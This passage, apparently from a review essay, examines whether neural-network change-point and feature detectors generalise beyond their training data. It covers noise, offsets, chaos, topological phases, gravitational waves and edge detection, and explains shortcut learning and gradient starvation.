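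### Heavy tails and the rescaling step

The Cauchy test is the most extreme of the four. In 100 readings of this noise, the largest deviation is typically about 28, while a medium-sized jump at the midpoint is 1.6 high. One or two huge readings set the scale, so the jump takes up around 5 per cent of the rescaled range, compared with about a quarter in normal noise.

Wilkinson asked in *Proposer of the vote of thanks and contribution to the Discussion* whether this rescaling is safe when the noise has heavy tails. Li, Fearnhead and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Authors’ reply to the Discussion of ‘Automatic change-point detection in time series’* that it may not be, and suggested scaling by less extreme quantiles.

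In the original paper, Li and colleagues also trained simple networks on Cauchy noise, but a classical Wilcoxon test did better. That test uses only which of two readings is larger, so a reading of 28 counts no more than a reading of 3. The networks did better than the Wilcoxon test once the researchers clipped readings to within three standard deviations of the signal's mean. So when a network trained on normal noise does as well on Cauchy noise as one trained on Cauchy noise, both are still some way from the best available detector.

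The Cauchy result is still useful evidence that detection depends on the jump, because it counts against the use of a shortcut that the rescaling creates. A network could detect large jumps near the ends of a signal from the average of the rescaled readings alone, without using their order. In a flat signal with normal noise, this average is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the level rises by 5.4 after the fifth reading, the average rises to about 0.69, because nearly all the readings now lie in the upper part of the range.

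In Cauchy noise, a network that relied on the average would raise false alarms on most flat signals. The position of the bulk of the readings depends on whether the largest outlier is high or low, and about three quarters of flat signals would have averages more than 0.12 away from 0.5. If the networks performed as Li and colleagues describe, they can't have relied mainly on the average.

The noise experiments therefore support transfer to new noise and, to some extent, dependence. They do not test indifference to the background, because every background was a constant.

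It is less clear how far the results depend on the details of training. Nemeth (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks and contribution to the Discussion*, repeated the experiment with independent noise using two alternatives to ReLU units. All versions beat CUSUM when given enough training signals, but with few, the error rate varied considerably with the type of unit. He didn't change the noise between training and testing. But if the type of unit affects performance even on familiar signals, ReLU networks' results on unfamiliar signals may not hold for networks with other units.

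### A different starting level

The same kind of network can fail after a much simpler change than Cauchy noise. Chen and Chen, in *Discussion of Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning*, left out the rescaling and trained networks on signals that started at level 0. They then added a random constant between −2 and 2 to each test signal. Adding a constant neither creates nor removes a jump, but the networks performed poorly, even after training on 1,600 signals.

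A network trained on such signals may simply check for a departure from zero. In noisy data, this can work better than looking for the jump itself. Suppose the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a jump of height h comes after the fifth of 100 readings. A detector that compares the levels before and after the jump has only five noisy readings from which to estimate the first level, so its expected CUSUM value is 2.2h. A detector that takes the first level to be exactly zero can average the other 95 readings and obtain 9.7h. For a jump at the midpoint, the values are 5h and 7.1h.

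The labels here follow the jump exactly, but the network receives only noisy readings, and a departure from zero is easier to detect in these than a difference between two levels. Training therefore favours the wrong rule, which is to check for a departure from zero. Chen and Chen's results fit this explanation, since networks trained without rescaling did better than those trained with it when the test signals also started at zero.

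In the experiment, each noise value included half of the previous one, so the average of a flat signal had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The added constant was larger than 0.8 in 60 per cent of cases, which put the average more than four standard deviations from zero. A detector that tests for departures from zero would wrongly report a jump in nearly all of those cases.

In their reply, Li and colleagues accepted the point. They wrote that an analyst may regard the change-point as the main difference between the two groups of signals, but if all the training signals start at zero, the network may end up testing for a departure from a zero mean. This is a direct counterexample to the general hypothesis. The networks were trained on correctly labelled jump signals and were accurate on similar ones, but they had not learned to detect jumps in a way that transfers to unfamiliar signals.

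Rescaling solves the problem by removing the offset before the signal reaches the network. Chen and Chen report that adding a random constant to each training signal also works. Here the network has to learn to ignore the offset. But the training signals then include the same kind of change as the test signals, so this result doesn't show that the network would ignore a kind of background missing from its training data.

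Chen and Chen also conjecture that a network should do well, given enough training data, if every possible test signal could also have occurred in training. This is too generous if taken literally. Normally distributed noise can in principle produce any signal, including a flat signal with one reading at 28, but the probability of a reading that extreme is about 10⁻¹⁷², so no real training set would contain one. Even unlimited data would lead the network towards the ideal detector for the training noise, and we saw that the ideal detector depends on the noise.

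In another experiment, they added a time-reversed copy of each signal to the training set with the same label, since reversing a signal does not change whether it contains a jump. This improved accuracy considerably, especially when there were few signals to start with. The original networks may have treated the two directions of time differently, or the extra data alone may have helped. Comparing a network's answers on each signal and its reversal would distinguish these explanations.

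### Jumps that are much rarer than in training

Jumps can also be rarer in practice than in the training data. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, half the signals have a jump, but in most monitoring tasks changes are rare, as Cribben and Anastasiou pointed out in the discussion. Suppose a detector is wrong on 5 per cent of signals with a jump and 5 per cent of those without, and one window in 100 contains a jump. Among 10,000 windows, it will find 95 of the 100 jumps and raise 495 false alarms. About five in six alarms will then be false, which may make the detector useless even if the network has learned to recognise jumps well.

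Li and colleagues suggest giving false alarms more weight in training. If the network's score is accurate, one can also adjust the threshold after training to match how common jumps are. When half the signals have a jump, "jump" is the more probable answer if the raw score z, which ideally equals the log Bayes factor, exceeds 0. When only one in 100 has a jump, z has to exceed ln 99, or about 4.6. This correction relies on high scores being accurate, but in the pulsar experiment the network's scores were already too low above about 2.

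### Telling jumps from other changes

Training only on jumps and flat signals does not teach a network to classify ramps correctly. Li and colleagues also trained a deeper network on five kinds of signal, including ramps. These serve as hard negatives because their level changes, as it does in a jump, but they contain no jump. The network trained on 10,000 signals of 400 readings each and received both the readings and their squares. One comparison method used a set of likelihood tests with the kind of change specified in advance. Another ran tests for all three kinds of change and chose the best explanation.

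The table gives the percentage of each kind that the methods classified correctly, on 2,500 test signals from the same source.

| Signal | Weak changes: kind known | Weak: kind unknown | Weak: network | Strong changes: kind known | Strong: kind unknown | Strong: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 97.9 | 94.6 | 80.6 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| Jump in level | 84.4 | 81.6 | 88.8 | 100 | 77.8 | 98.6 |
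| Change in variance | 83.5 | 82.9 | 85.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.1 |
| Steady slope | 99.6 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| Change in slope | 87.3 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 91.5 |
| All | 90.6 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 96.7 |

When the changes were weak, the network recognised more jumps than the tests set up with prior knowledge of what to look for, but it also misclassified 19 per cent of the flat signals, compared with 2 per cent for those tests. It was more likely to report a change, so recognising more jumps doesn't show that it was better at detecting them. When the changes were strong, it recognised nearly all the jumps and 93 per cent of the steady slopes. A network can therefore learn to tell a jump from a steady slope when the training set contains both, with different labels.

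The network may have had help from an incidental feature, the noise level. The noise had a variance of 0.49 in the simulations of level changes and 0.25 in those of slope changes, so the standard deviations differ by 40 per cent. With 400 readings, one can estimate the standard deviation to within about 4 per cent, and the squared readings make this easier. The network could therefore have separated many level changes from slope changes by their noise alone. Because the test signals had the same noise levels, we can't tell from the scores whether it did. Testing the network with the noise levels swapped would settle this.

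Another simulation has the same problem. Each signal was either flat or changed in both level and variance at the same moment. With weak changes, the network classified 96.5 per cent of 15,000 test signals correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a likelihood test. With strong changes, both were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Because the two changes always coincided, a network that monitored only the variance might also have done well, but it would fail on signals where only the level jumped. These experiments show that networks can learn difficult distinctions within one family of signals. They don't test whether that learning transfers to other families, and it remains uncertain whether the networks relied on the jump.

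### Sensor data from a new person

Li and colleagues also used recordings from people who carried motion sensors while they stood still, walked, jogged, skipped, and went up and down stairs. The sensors took 100 readings a second along three axes. The researchers cut the recordings into seven-second windows, each containing one activity or one transition between two. The network chose among 28 labels, such as "walk" or "walk, then stairs up". The researchers trained it on six people and tested it on a seventh, for whom it labelled 96 per cent of the windows correctly. The paper does not give another method's score for comparison.

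A new person is a real change of source, because people differ in their gait. But there was only one test person, and the 1,035 test windows were far from independent, because the researchers drew 15 from each of about 69 stretches of activity and transitions. The activities and labels were also the same as in training.

The network also may not have been detecting changes as such. To answer "walk, then stairs up", it has to recognise both activities, and recognising them in order is enough to identify the transition. One of its errors is consistent with this. When the researchers moved the window along a whole recording, the network placed one transition from walking to climbing stairs too late, which they attribute to the similarity of the two activities. The result supports transfer of activity recognition to a new person, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a transition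 between two activities absent from its training data.

Wilkinson noted that the paper's theory doesn't cover the network used here. The guarantees apply to simple layered networks, and this one has 21 blocks of convolutional layers with connections that skip over layers. The test is therefore the only evidence that it works.

### Jumps on curved backgrounds

None of these experiments tests jump detection while varying the shape of the background. *Approximating a Function with a Jump Discontinuity* (Muzaffar, Levin and Werman, 2024) comes closer. It describes a network with ten convolutional layers trained on noisy samples of smooth curves with one jump each. The network has to find the two neighbouring samples between which the jump lies. The curves consist of cubic pieces, each between 0.3 and 0.5 wide, on an interval of length 1. Their coefficients are random, so the training set contains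 a wide variety of gentle bends.

They compared the network with two older methods, one based on differences between samples and the other on a fixed filter. In 1,000 trials for each combination of jump height and noise level, the network found the right interval two to ten times as often as the older methods. To do this, it must tolerate many backgrounds, which is more than the experiments with constant backgrounds required.

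Part of that tolerance comes from the input, which includes the first, second and third differences between samples as well as the samples themselves. Differences suppress a smooth background. With 40 evenly spaced samples, a straight slope that rises by 2 over the interval adds only about 0.05 to each first difference and nothing to the second, while a jump of 1 still produces a difference of about 1. Differences also amplify noise, and third differences multiply its standard deviation by 4.5. The network therefore has to learn how to combine the differences with averages over longer stretches, but it doesn't have to learn from scratch that abrupt changes matter more than smooth ones.

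The paper doesn't establish whether the tolerance extends beyond the training family. The two functions in its worked examples have the same form as the training functions, and it describes those in the large comparison only as piecewise smooth. A background with ten full waves across the interval would test this, because cubic pieces 0.3 wide can't fit it.

The task also doesn't test whether the network's output depends on the jump. Every training signal has a jump, and the network outputs a probability for each interval. These probabilities add up to 1 even when a signal has no jump. One could remove the jump and check whether the highest probability falls towards 1 in 39, the value for pure guessing with 40 samples. If it stayed high, the network would be responding to something else at that position. The result therefore supports the view that smooth backgrounds of a familiar kind don't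 affect where the network locates a jump, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Shocks in simulated flows

The widest gap between training and test signals occurs in fluid dynamics. When a gas flows faster than sound, its pressure and density can change abruptly across a thin front called a shock. Many simulation programs divide space into cells and describe the flow inside each cell with a polynomial. This is efficient where the flow is smooth, but near a shock the polynomial oscillates, which can ruin the simulation. The program must therefore find the cells that contain a shock and switch them to a cruder but more stable method.

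Beck, Zeifang and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Network based Shock Detection and Localization Approach for Discontinuous Galerkin*, trained a convolutional network to find these cells. They adapted a method for finding edges in photographs, treating the flow inside a cell as the image and the shock as the edge. They trained the network on analytic functions, which are formulas rather than simulated flows, and then used it in simulations of the Euler equations, which describe gas without friction. They also compared it with two classical shock indicators. They report that the simulations were stable from the start, even in the early phases when the flow changes violently, and that the network needed no adjustment and was affected very little by the grid's resolution.

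Here the network is trained on formulas and applied to the output of a physical simulation. The two differ less than it sounds, because the network receives one cell at a time, and most smooth functions look alike within a small cell. For example, if a sine wave completes one cycle across 100 cells, it departs from a straight line by at most 0.05 per cent of its amplitude inside any one cell. A training set of simple formulas can therefore cover nearly all the smooth backgrounds that the simulation will produce, even though none of the formulas resembles the flow as a whole.

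The resolution result is more informative because a coarser grid gives the network more strongly curved backgrounds. With 10 cells instead of 100, the same wave departs from a straight line by up to 5 per cent of its amplitude. If the network performs equally well on both grids, this is evidence that it is somewhat insensitive to the background.

Beck and colleagues wanted the network to flag steep gradients as well as shocks, since both cause trouble for the polynomials. This makes sense in a simulation, where a true discontinuity can't be distinguished on a grid from a front much thinner than a cell. But flagging a smooth, steep ramp then counts as a correct detection, whereas in a test of the hypothesis it might count as a false alarm.

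Labels made a larger difference in some earlier work that Beck and colleagues describe. In one case, researchers labelled a cell as troubled if an existing correction method would have changed the solution there by more than a chosen amount. The resulting network could essentially imitate the correction method. But because the labels depended only on how that method behaved, training did not require the network to learn where the shocks were.

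Using a detector inside a simulation is a stricter test than classifying separate signals, in one respect. If the network misses a shock, the oscillations grow and become part of its input at the next step, so a stable run requires it to catch the dangerous shocks repeatedly. False alarms do much less harm, because the program only uses the cruder method in a cell where it wasn't needed. A detector that flagged every cell would also keep the simulation stable. Stability is therefore good evidence that the network detects shocks, but measuring its false alarms requires counting the cells it flags in smooth parts of the flow.

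## Do networks trained on other kinds of signal transfer in the same way?

Jump detectors worked with new kinds of noise but failed when the starting level changed. This pattern may be specific to jumps, so this section looks at networks that recognise other features, such as chaos, phases of matter, gravitational waves, damping in a building and edges in photographs. Most of these features have no simple formula for the ideal detector, so it is harder to establish what a network has learned.

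### Chaos in unfamiliar systems

A system is chaotic if two almost identical starting points lead to very different futures. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast the two trajectories separate. A small initial distance d₀ between them grows roughly as d₀·e^(λt), so a positive λ means chaos. A standard example is the logistic map, which computes each value from the previous one as x_(n+1) = μ·x_n·(1 − x_n). With μ = 3.5 the values repeat every four steps, and with μ = 3.8 they are chaotic.

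In *Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning*, Boullé, Dallas and colleagues (2019) trained five kinds of network to tell chaotic from non-chaotic series of 1,000 values from the logistic map. They then tested the networks on the sine-circle map, a different rule that also has regular and chaotic regimes. The table gives the percentage of series that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. The last row is calculated from the proportions of chaotic series, which were 24 per cent for the logistic map and 35 per cent for the sine-circle map.

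| Network | Logistic map (familiar) | Sine-circle map (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with long filters | 98.8 | 89.8 |
| One hidden layer | 99.5 | 64.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| Convolutional, with short filters | 95.3 | 54.0 |
| Residual (deep convolutional) | 96.7 | 44.8 |
| Always answering "not chaotic" | 76 | 65 |

Only one of the five networks transferred to the new map. The other four did no better on it than a program that ignores its input, although three of them had scored above 95 per cent on the familiar map. Boullé and colleagues blame batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network using averages from the training data, which are wrong for a new system. This may explain the two worst results, but the networks with one and three hidden layers also failed, and they don't use batch normalisation.

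It is less clear that the successful network learned to recognise chaos. For the two maps, the researchers labelled a series chaotic only if λ was positive and its values were spread widely enough, because λ alone misclassified some regular series. A network that measured only the spread might therefore do well on both maps.

A harder test used labels based on λ alone. The researchers trained the long-filter network on x, one variable of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for their chaotic solutions. They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts among other things and has far more degrees of freedom. The network correctly classified 94.4 per cent of 1,000 new series, half of which were chaotic. It recognised 99.8 per cent of the chaotic series but only 54.8 per cent of the slow periodic ones, and labelled the rest of those as chaotic.

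The periodic series in the training set all oscillated quickly. The network had apparently learned only the kinds of regularity in its training data, and it classified slower periodic series as chaotic. After training on the Lorenz variable z instead, which includes slow oscillations, it classified 95.6 per cent of the slow periodic series correctly.

The physical similarity of two systems was a poor predictor of transfer between them. The network trained on the Lorenz variable x scored 94.4 per cent on flame fronts but only 78.2 per cent on z, which comes from the same three equations as x. Two thirds of the Lorenz series are chaotic, so always answering "chaotic" would have scored 67 per cent on them.

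Corbetta and de Jong (2023), in *How neural networks learn to classify chaotic time series*, examined networks of the same design and concluded that the relation between the periodicity of the input and the periodicity of the network's internal activations is key to performance. This makes sense for a convolutional network, because an input that repeats every four readings produces activations that also repeat every four readings. Such a network could classify series well by checking for repetition, without estimating how fast trajectories separate. Testing it on random noise would show which rule it uses, because noise never repeats but isn't chaotic. Boullé and colleagues left noise for later work.

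Another detector did cope with random disturbances. *Detecting chaos in lineage-trees* (2021) tested its network on families of systems whose dynamics differ qualitatively from those in training. It reports that on two of these families the network beat the other methods and remained almost perfect under fairly strong noise. This makes it less likely that the network simply checks for repetition, since noise would also disrupt the repetition in regular series.

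### Good scores without learning from the input

The last row of the chaos table shows how well one can do without looking at the signal. *SignalNet*, the study of a network that breaks signals into sine waves, makes a similar comparison with a "learning threshold", the error one should expect, at worst, from a network that has learned only how the answers are distributed. For example, suppose the amplitude of a wave is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, so a network with that error may have learned nothing from its input.

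The study varied how coarsely the instrument recorded each reading. With three bits per reading, the networks always beat the threshold. With one bit, which records only whether a reading is positive or negative, the network that counted the waves and the one that estimated their amplitudes did not. The amplitude result is unsurprising, because doubling the height of a single noise-free wave does not change the sign of any reading.

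Even so, the one-bit networks had smaller errors than the traditional algorithms. Beating an established method is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the feature, since it may only have learned which answers are common. *SignalNet* also claims nearly ideal performance on out-of-distribution data, but this is for estimating a single wave's parameters.

### Phases of matter

The closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis comes from physics, where theory identifies a feature that should survive the change of conditions. *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks* considers particles that hop along a chain of paired sites. The link within each pair has strength v, and the link between neighbouring pairs has strength w. When v is smaller than w, the chain is in a topological phase and has states concentrated at its two ends, called edge states.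 When v is larger than w, the edge states disappear. Small random variations in the links, known as disorder, leave the edge states in place.

The networks received a picture of all the chain's states, arranged by energy, and had to classify the chain's phase. The edge states occupy the two middle columns of this picture, so a network could do this using the ends of those columns. The researchers trained 100 networks on chains without disorder. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them learned the training data perfectly.

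Five of the 100 networks reproduced the map of phases well on disordered chains, averaging 84 per cent accuracy. The other 95 averaged 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. When the researchers added slightly disordered chains to the training set, the number of successful networks rose to 22.

Most networks had apparently found another way to solve the original task. Without disorder, the states away from the edges also change gradually as v increases, so a combination of them indicates the phase. Even weak disorder breaks this relationship. The edge states were present and, apart from small effects of the chain's finite length, perfectly predictive, yet most networks did not use them. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that networks always learn the defining feature under these conditions.

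Ordinary test accuracy did not identify the networks that would later fail. On chains without disorder, those networks averaged 97 per cent, while the ones that later succeeded averaged 95.5 per cent. The successful networks tended to place the boundary between the phases at a v/w of 0.90 to 0.95 instead of 1. The researchers suggest that these networks may have responded to the finite length of the chains, whereas the labels came from a calculation for an infinite chain. If so, some of their "errors" came from relying on the edge states, and choosing the network with the best test score would have favoured the kind that later failed.

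The study's abstract recommends using activation maps, a type of attribution map, to choose a network that has learned a known characteristic of the phase. The results support this advice only weakly. Networks whose maps highlighted the edge states were more likely to transfer, but one of them scored 52.3 per cent on disordered chains, while a network whose map put little weight on the edge states scored 91.7 per cent. The researchers call the maps inconclusive, which fits the general limits of attribution maps.

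They had more success with these two networks when they compared internal activations. In the network that transferred, chains with moderate disorder produced activations similar to those of ordinary chains in the same phase. In the network that failed to transfer, the activations for disordered chains formed separate groups. Two networks are too few to show how reliable this check is.

### A building with different foundations

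A network in structural engineering failed in a similar way. In *A convolutional neural network deep learning method for model class selection*, Impraimakis (2023) trained a network to identify the type of damping in a simulated two-storey building from its movement during earthquakes. Damping makes vibrations die away. One type depends on the building's mass alone, and the other on both mass and stiffness.

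If the structure responds linearly, a vibration with angular frequency ω fades at the rate α₁/2 for the first type and (α₁ + α₂ω²)/2 for the second, where α₁ and α₂ are constants. The rate therefore depends on frequency only for the second type, where faster vibrations fade sooner. This is true however the building stands on the ground.

But the network had learned from a single building with fixed supports. Using the displacement of one corner, it misclassified 2 of 10 new signals. Impraimakis then allowed some of the supports to rotate, as they might after damage to the foundations, and the network misclassified 7 of 10. He reached the same conclusion with velocity and acceleration signals.

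With only ten signals, someone guessing between two types would make at least seven errors about 17 per cent of the time, so the result shows that the network was no longer reliable but not that it was systematically wrong. Again, the problem wasn't visible in the training results, as the loss was low and training accuracy reached 100 per cent. In earlier tests with a network that was too small, poor predictions had come with a high training loss.

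### Gravitational waves in new noise

Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which the two LIGO detectors in the United States record as faint vibrations. The detectors also pick up glitches, short bursts of noise that can look like a merger. A merger should appear in both detectors at almost the same time, whereas a glitch usually appears in only one.

*SiGMa-Net II* (Narayan, More and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 24,000 simulated mergers and 24,000 real glitches of six types. Each input was a picture with one detector's data in each half. On familiar data, the network had a 93 per cent probability of rating a random merger as more merger-like than a random glitch.

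They then changed the mergers and the glitches separately. When real mergers replaced the simulated ones, the network did about as well as before, although this test had only 60 mergers and 60 glitches. When the glitches came from four other search programs, the probability fell to about 82.5 per cent, even though these glitches belonged to the six types used in training. Adding glitch types absent from training hardly changed the result.

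The success with unfamiliar types suggests that the network had learned something about mergers in general, perhaps that they appear in both halves of the picture. Memorising six glitch shapes would have helped less with new types. But 258 of the 405 glitches in that test belonged to familiar types, so the network could have done worse on the new ones than its overall score indicates.

Narayan and colleagues attribute the drop to fundamental differences between the search programs, which they have not yet investigated. The drop may occur because these programs look for signals that match the expected shape of a merger, so the glitches they flag resemble mergers more closely and are harder for any detector to distinguish from real ones. In that case, the lower score wouldn't mean that the network had relied on a shortcut.

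The training data contained a possible shortcut. The researchers placed the simulated mergers in quiet stretches of noise and removed visible disturbances, but they left the noise around the glitches as it was. The network could therefore have used quietness as a sign of a merger. Its performance on real mergers, which nobody had selected for quiet conditions, is evidence against this. It recognised at least 80 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent of the simulated ones.

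*Learning and Interpreting Gravitational-Wave Features from CNNs with a Random Forest Approach* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives some direct evidence of what such networks compute. The team trained a network to separate mergers from ordinary noise, then measured how well its last convolutional layer agreed between the two detectors. They gave these measurements and the network's own output to a second classifier. At ten false alarms a month, the combination was 21 per cent more sensitive than the network alone. The layer therefore contained useful information about agreement between the detectors, and the network's own output may not have made full use of it. But the second classifier had also learned from examples of glitches, which the network had not, so part of the gain may have come from those.

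Heisenberg and Hemmatyar (2026), in *Identifiability Limits of Gravitational Wave Phase Deviations*, isolated the effect of noise more carefully. Their network classified simulated waves as obeying general relativity or deviating from it in one of six ways. They added each sample of noise to one example of every class, so the noise could not indicate the class. They trained networks on either artificial Gaussian noise or noise recorded by the LIGO detector at Hanford, and tested each network on both.

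| Training noise | Correct in Gaussian noise (%) | Correct in recorded noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| Recorded | 21.7 | 21.0 |

Training on artificial noise was almost as good as training on real data. The scores were low mostly because the task was hard, with many deviations too weak to detect. Guessing would score 14.3 per cent, and in the main Gaussian experiment a reference method that knew the properties of each source reached only 22.6 per cent. The networks' scores therefore had little room to fall.

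The change in noise was also smaller than it may seem. Heisenberg and Hemmatyar excluded recordings with unusually strong noise. Before giving the network a signal, they subtracted the best-fitting wave allowed by general relativity and adjusted the remainder for the noise spectrum. Some of the robustness comes from this preparation, as it did with the rescaling of jump signals.

### Edges in photographs

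An edge is the image version of a jump, so we might expect a network trained on photographs to learn to detect edges whatever their colours. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on small square patches, some with an edge between two randomly coloured halves and others with random noise.

A single unit that computes a weighted sum can't do this task, for the same reason that it can't detect both upward and downward jumps. Le and Kayal found that one such unit scored about 50 per cent after training, while a small network with three filters and an output layer scored 99.9 per cent. So a network can learn to detect edges in many colours if the labels require it. But the task included no plain patches of a single colour, so a high score doesn't show that the network could tell an edge from a smooth surface.

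Networks trained to recognise objects were worse at detecting edges. In the second layer of VGG-16, an image network, the best units separated edges from noise only 60 to 63 per cent of the time. In the third layer, the best units scored between 87 and 98 per cent, depending on the angle of the edge. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose each unit's threshold using the test patches.

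To test whether colour mattered for whole photographs, they trained a smaller version of the network on ten kinds of object and changed the colours of the test images. They also built a version whose first layer responded to edges regardless of their colours. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, using weights that add up to zero, and takes its absolute value, as the CUSUM statistic does with readings. It does this separately for red, green and blue, then adds the results. A photographic negative reverses the sign of each weighted sum but leaves its absolute value unchanged.

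| Network | Normal images (%) | Negatives (%) | Shifted colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| With edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Standard, trained with shifted colours | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |

The standard network lost most of its accuracy on negatives, which change the colours but not the shapes. It could still detect many edges. In an early layer, its best units separated edges from noise 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent for the edge units. But the responses of the standard network's units varied almost twice as much from one edge to another, so it had learned edges in combination with colours.

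This case tests the hypothesis less directly than it may seem, because the labels named objects, not edges. Colour helps identify many objects, as the edge-based network's lower accuracy on normal images confirms. The experiment shows that a network can train on images full of edges without learning edges as a separate feature.

### The pattern across the cases

High accuracy on familiar signals did not guarantee success on new ones. The residual network for chaos, 95 of the 100 phase networks and the building classifier all learned their training tasks well, then failed on new signals with the same defining feature. Transfer seems to depend on whether the new signals change something that the network relies on. Gravitational-wave networks worked with new noise when careful preparation had removed much of its influence. The chaos network worked on an entirely different physical system, but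 failed on slow oscillations of a kind absent from its training data.

Jump detectors fit this pattern too. In the other cases, the outcome can depend on the network's design, and even on its random starting weights, when the training data stay the same. So we can't predict from the signals alone that a network will learn their dominant feature.

It is much harder to say how often transfer succeeds, because researchers choose which networks and tests to report. In the chaos study, Boullé and colleagues varied the number of filters in their best network and found that its accuracy on the sine-circle map fell from 85 to about 65 per cent as the number grew. They then chose a small number, so the reported 89.8 per cent partly reflects a choice made using the new map's labels, which someone facing a truly unfamiliar system would not have. The test on flame fronts is less affected by such choices,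 but the researchers ran it only with the network that had already done best. They also switched to training on z after seeing the failure on slow oscillations.

The phase study shows how large the effect of selective reporting could be. If each network has a 5 per cent chance of transferring, a team that trains ten has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. If the team published only that network, readers would see an accuracy of about 84 per cent and might conclude that transfer is normal. The study avoided this by reporting all 100 networks.

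Studying tasks that networks are known to fail can also make transfer look rarer than it is. The researchers chose disordered chains because earlier work had found that standard networks struggle with them, and they wanted to understand why. Le and Kayal likewise started from known failures on negatives and shifted colours. The 5 per cent success rate is therefore reliable evidence of difficulty on one hard task, but it does not show how often networks transfer in general.

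## Why does training favour some features over others?

In the study of phases of matter, the edge states were almost perfectly predictive, yet 95 of the 100 networks apparently relied on something else. This is partly because gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, takes each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest at that moment. A network therefore learns early whatever reduces the error quickly, which may not be the property that defines the class.

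### Two cues in a linear model

In a made-up example, each signal has a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the model receives two numbers from it, cue 1 (x₁) and cue 2 (x₂). Cue 1 is 3y in 90 per cent of signals and −3y in the rest, so it is large but sometimes wrong, like the sensor's offset in the earlier example. Cue 2 always equals y, so it is smaller but reliable, like the jump. The model's prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its sign gives the predicted label. Training adjusts w₁ and w₂ to minimise half the average squared difference between the prediction and y.

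Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average product of its cue and the remaining error. Both weights start at zero, so the remaining error at first equals the label. The average product is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for cue 1 and 1 for cue 2, so the first step sets the weights in the ratio 2.4 to 1. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by its cue. Cue 1 is three times as large as cue 2, so it has 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 times as much influence on the prediction.

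A cue's influence after the first step is therefore proportional to its predictivity and to the square of its amplitude. If cue 1 had amplitude a, its influence would be 0.8a² times that of cue 2, so cue 1 would have the greater influence whenever a was above about 1.12. The table shows how training continues with a step size of 0.1, with predictions for signals labelled +1.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction when the cues agree | Prediction when they disagree |
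|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.87 | −0.43 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 68 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

For the first 15 steps, the model's predictions follow cue 1 on every signal, so they are correct exactly when the two cues agree. Cue 2 alone predicts every label, so the best weights are (0, 1), but training approaches them slowly.

The speed depends on the average products of the cues, which form a matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 2.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, 9.66 and 0.34, are the speeds of learning along two perpendicular directions in weight space. The fast direction mainly raises w₁. The slow direction raises w₂ and lowers w₁, so the model has to move along it to replace cue 1 with cue 2, about 29 times more slowly than it moves along the fast direction. Larger steps help little, because the weights overshoot along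 the fast direction and diverge if the step size is above 2/9.66, or about 0.21.

Early in training, the "dominant" feature is the most available one. The defining property becomes dominant later only because the cues disagree in a tenth of the signals. If cue 1 were always right, every step would change the weights in a 3 to 1 ratio, and training would end at (0.3, 0.1). Cue 1 would supply nine tenths of every prediction, and the model's output would match cue 1 whenever the cues disagreed in new signals.

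Noise can also make the reliance on cue 1 permanent. Suppose cue 2 is y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, while cue 1 still disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of signals. The best weights are then about 0.20 and 0.26, so cue 1 contributes 0.59 to a typical prediction and cue 2 contributes 0.26. Further training would not change this, because cue 1 improves predictions on signals from the same source. Like cue 2, a small jump in heavy noise would contribute relatively little to predictions.

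### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error, which makes it even harder for a weak feature to catch up. Let a signal's margin, m, be the network's raw score times the label, so a large positive m is a confident correct answer. With cross-entropy, the signal's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and about 0.002 at 6, so signals that the network already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no further effect on the weights.

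In the two-cue example, suppose cue 1 is always right and its weight has reached 1 while w₂ is still 0. Every signal then has a margin of 3, and the pull on w₂ is about a tenth of its starting value. If cue 1 is instead wrong in 10 per cent of signals, those signals have a margin of −3 and pull strongly on w₂. The total pull is then about 28 per cent of its starting value, and more than two thirds of it comes from the signals where cue 1 is wrong.

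*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect, in which features that occur in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the term more generally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in two-class problems trained using cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, when there are two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled.

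The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights. The proof's "features" are mathematical directions derived from the network's gradients, and they don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would name, such as a jump or an offset.

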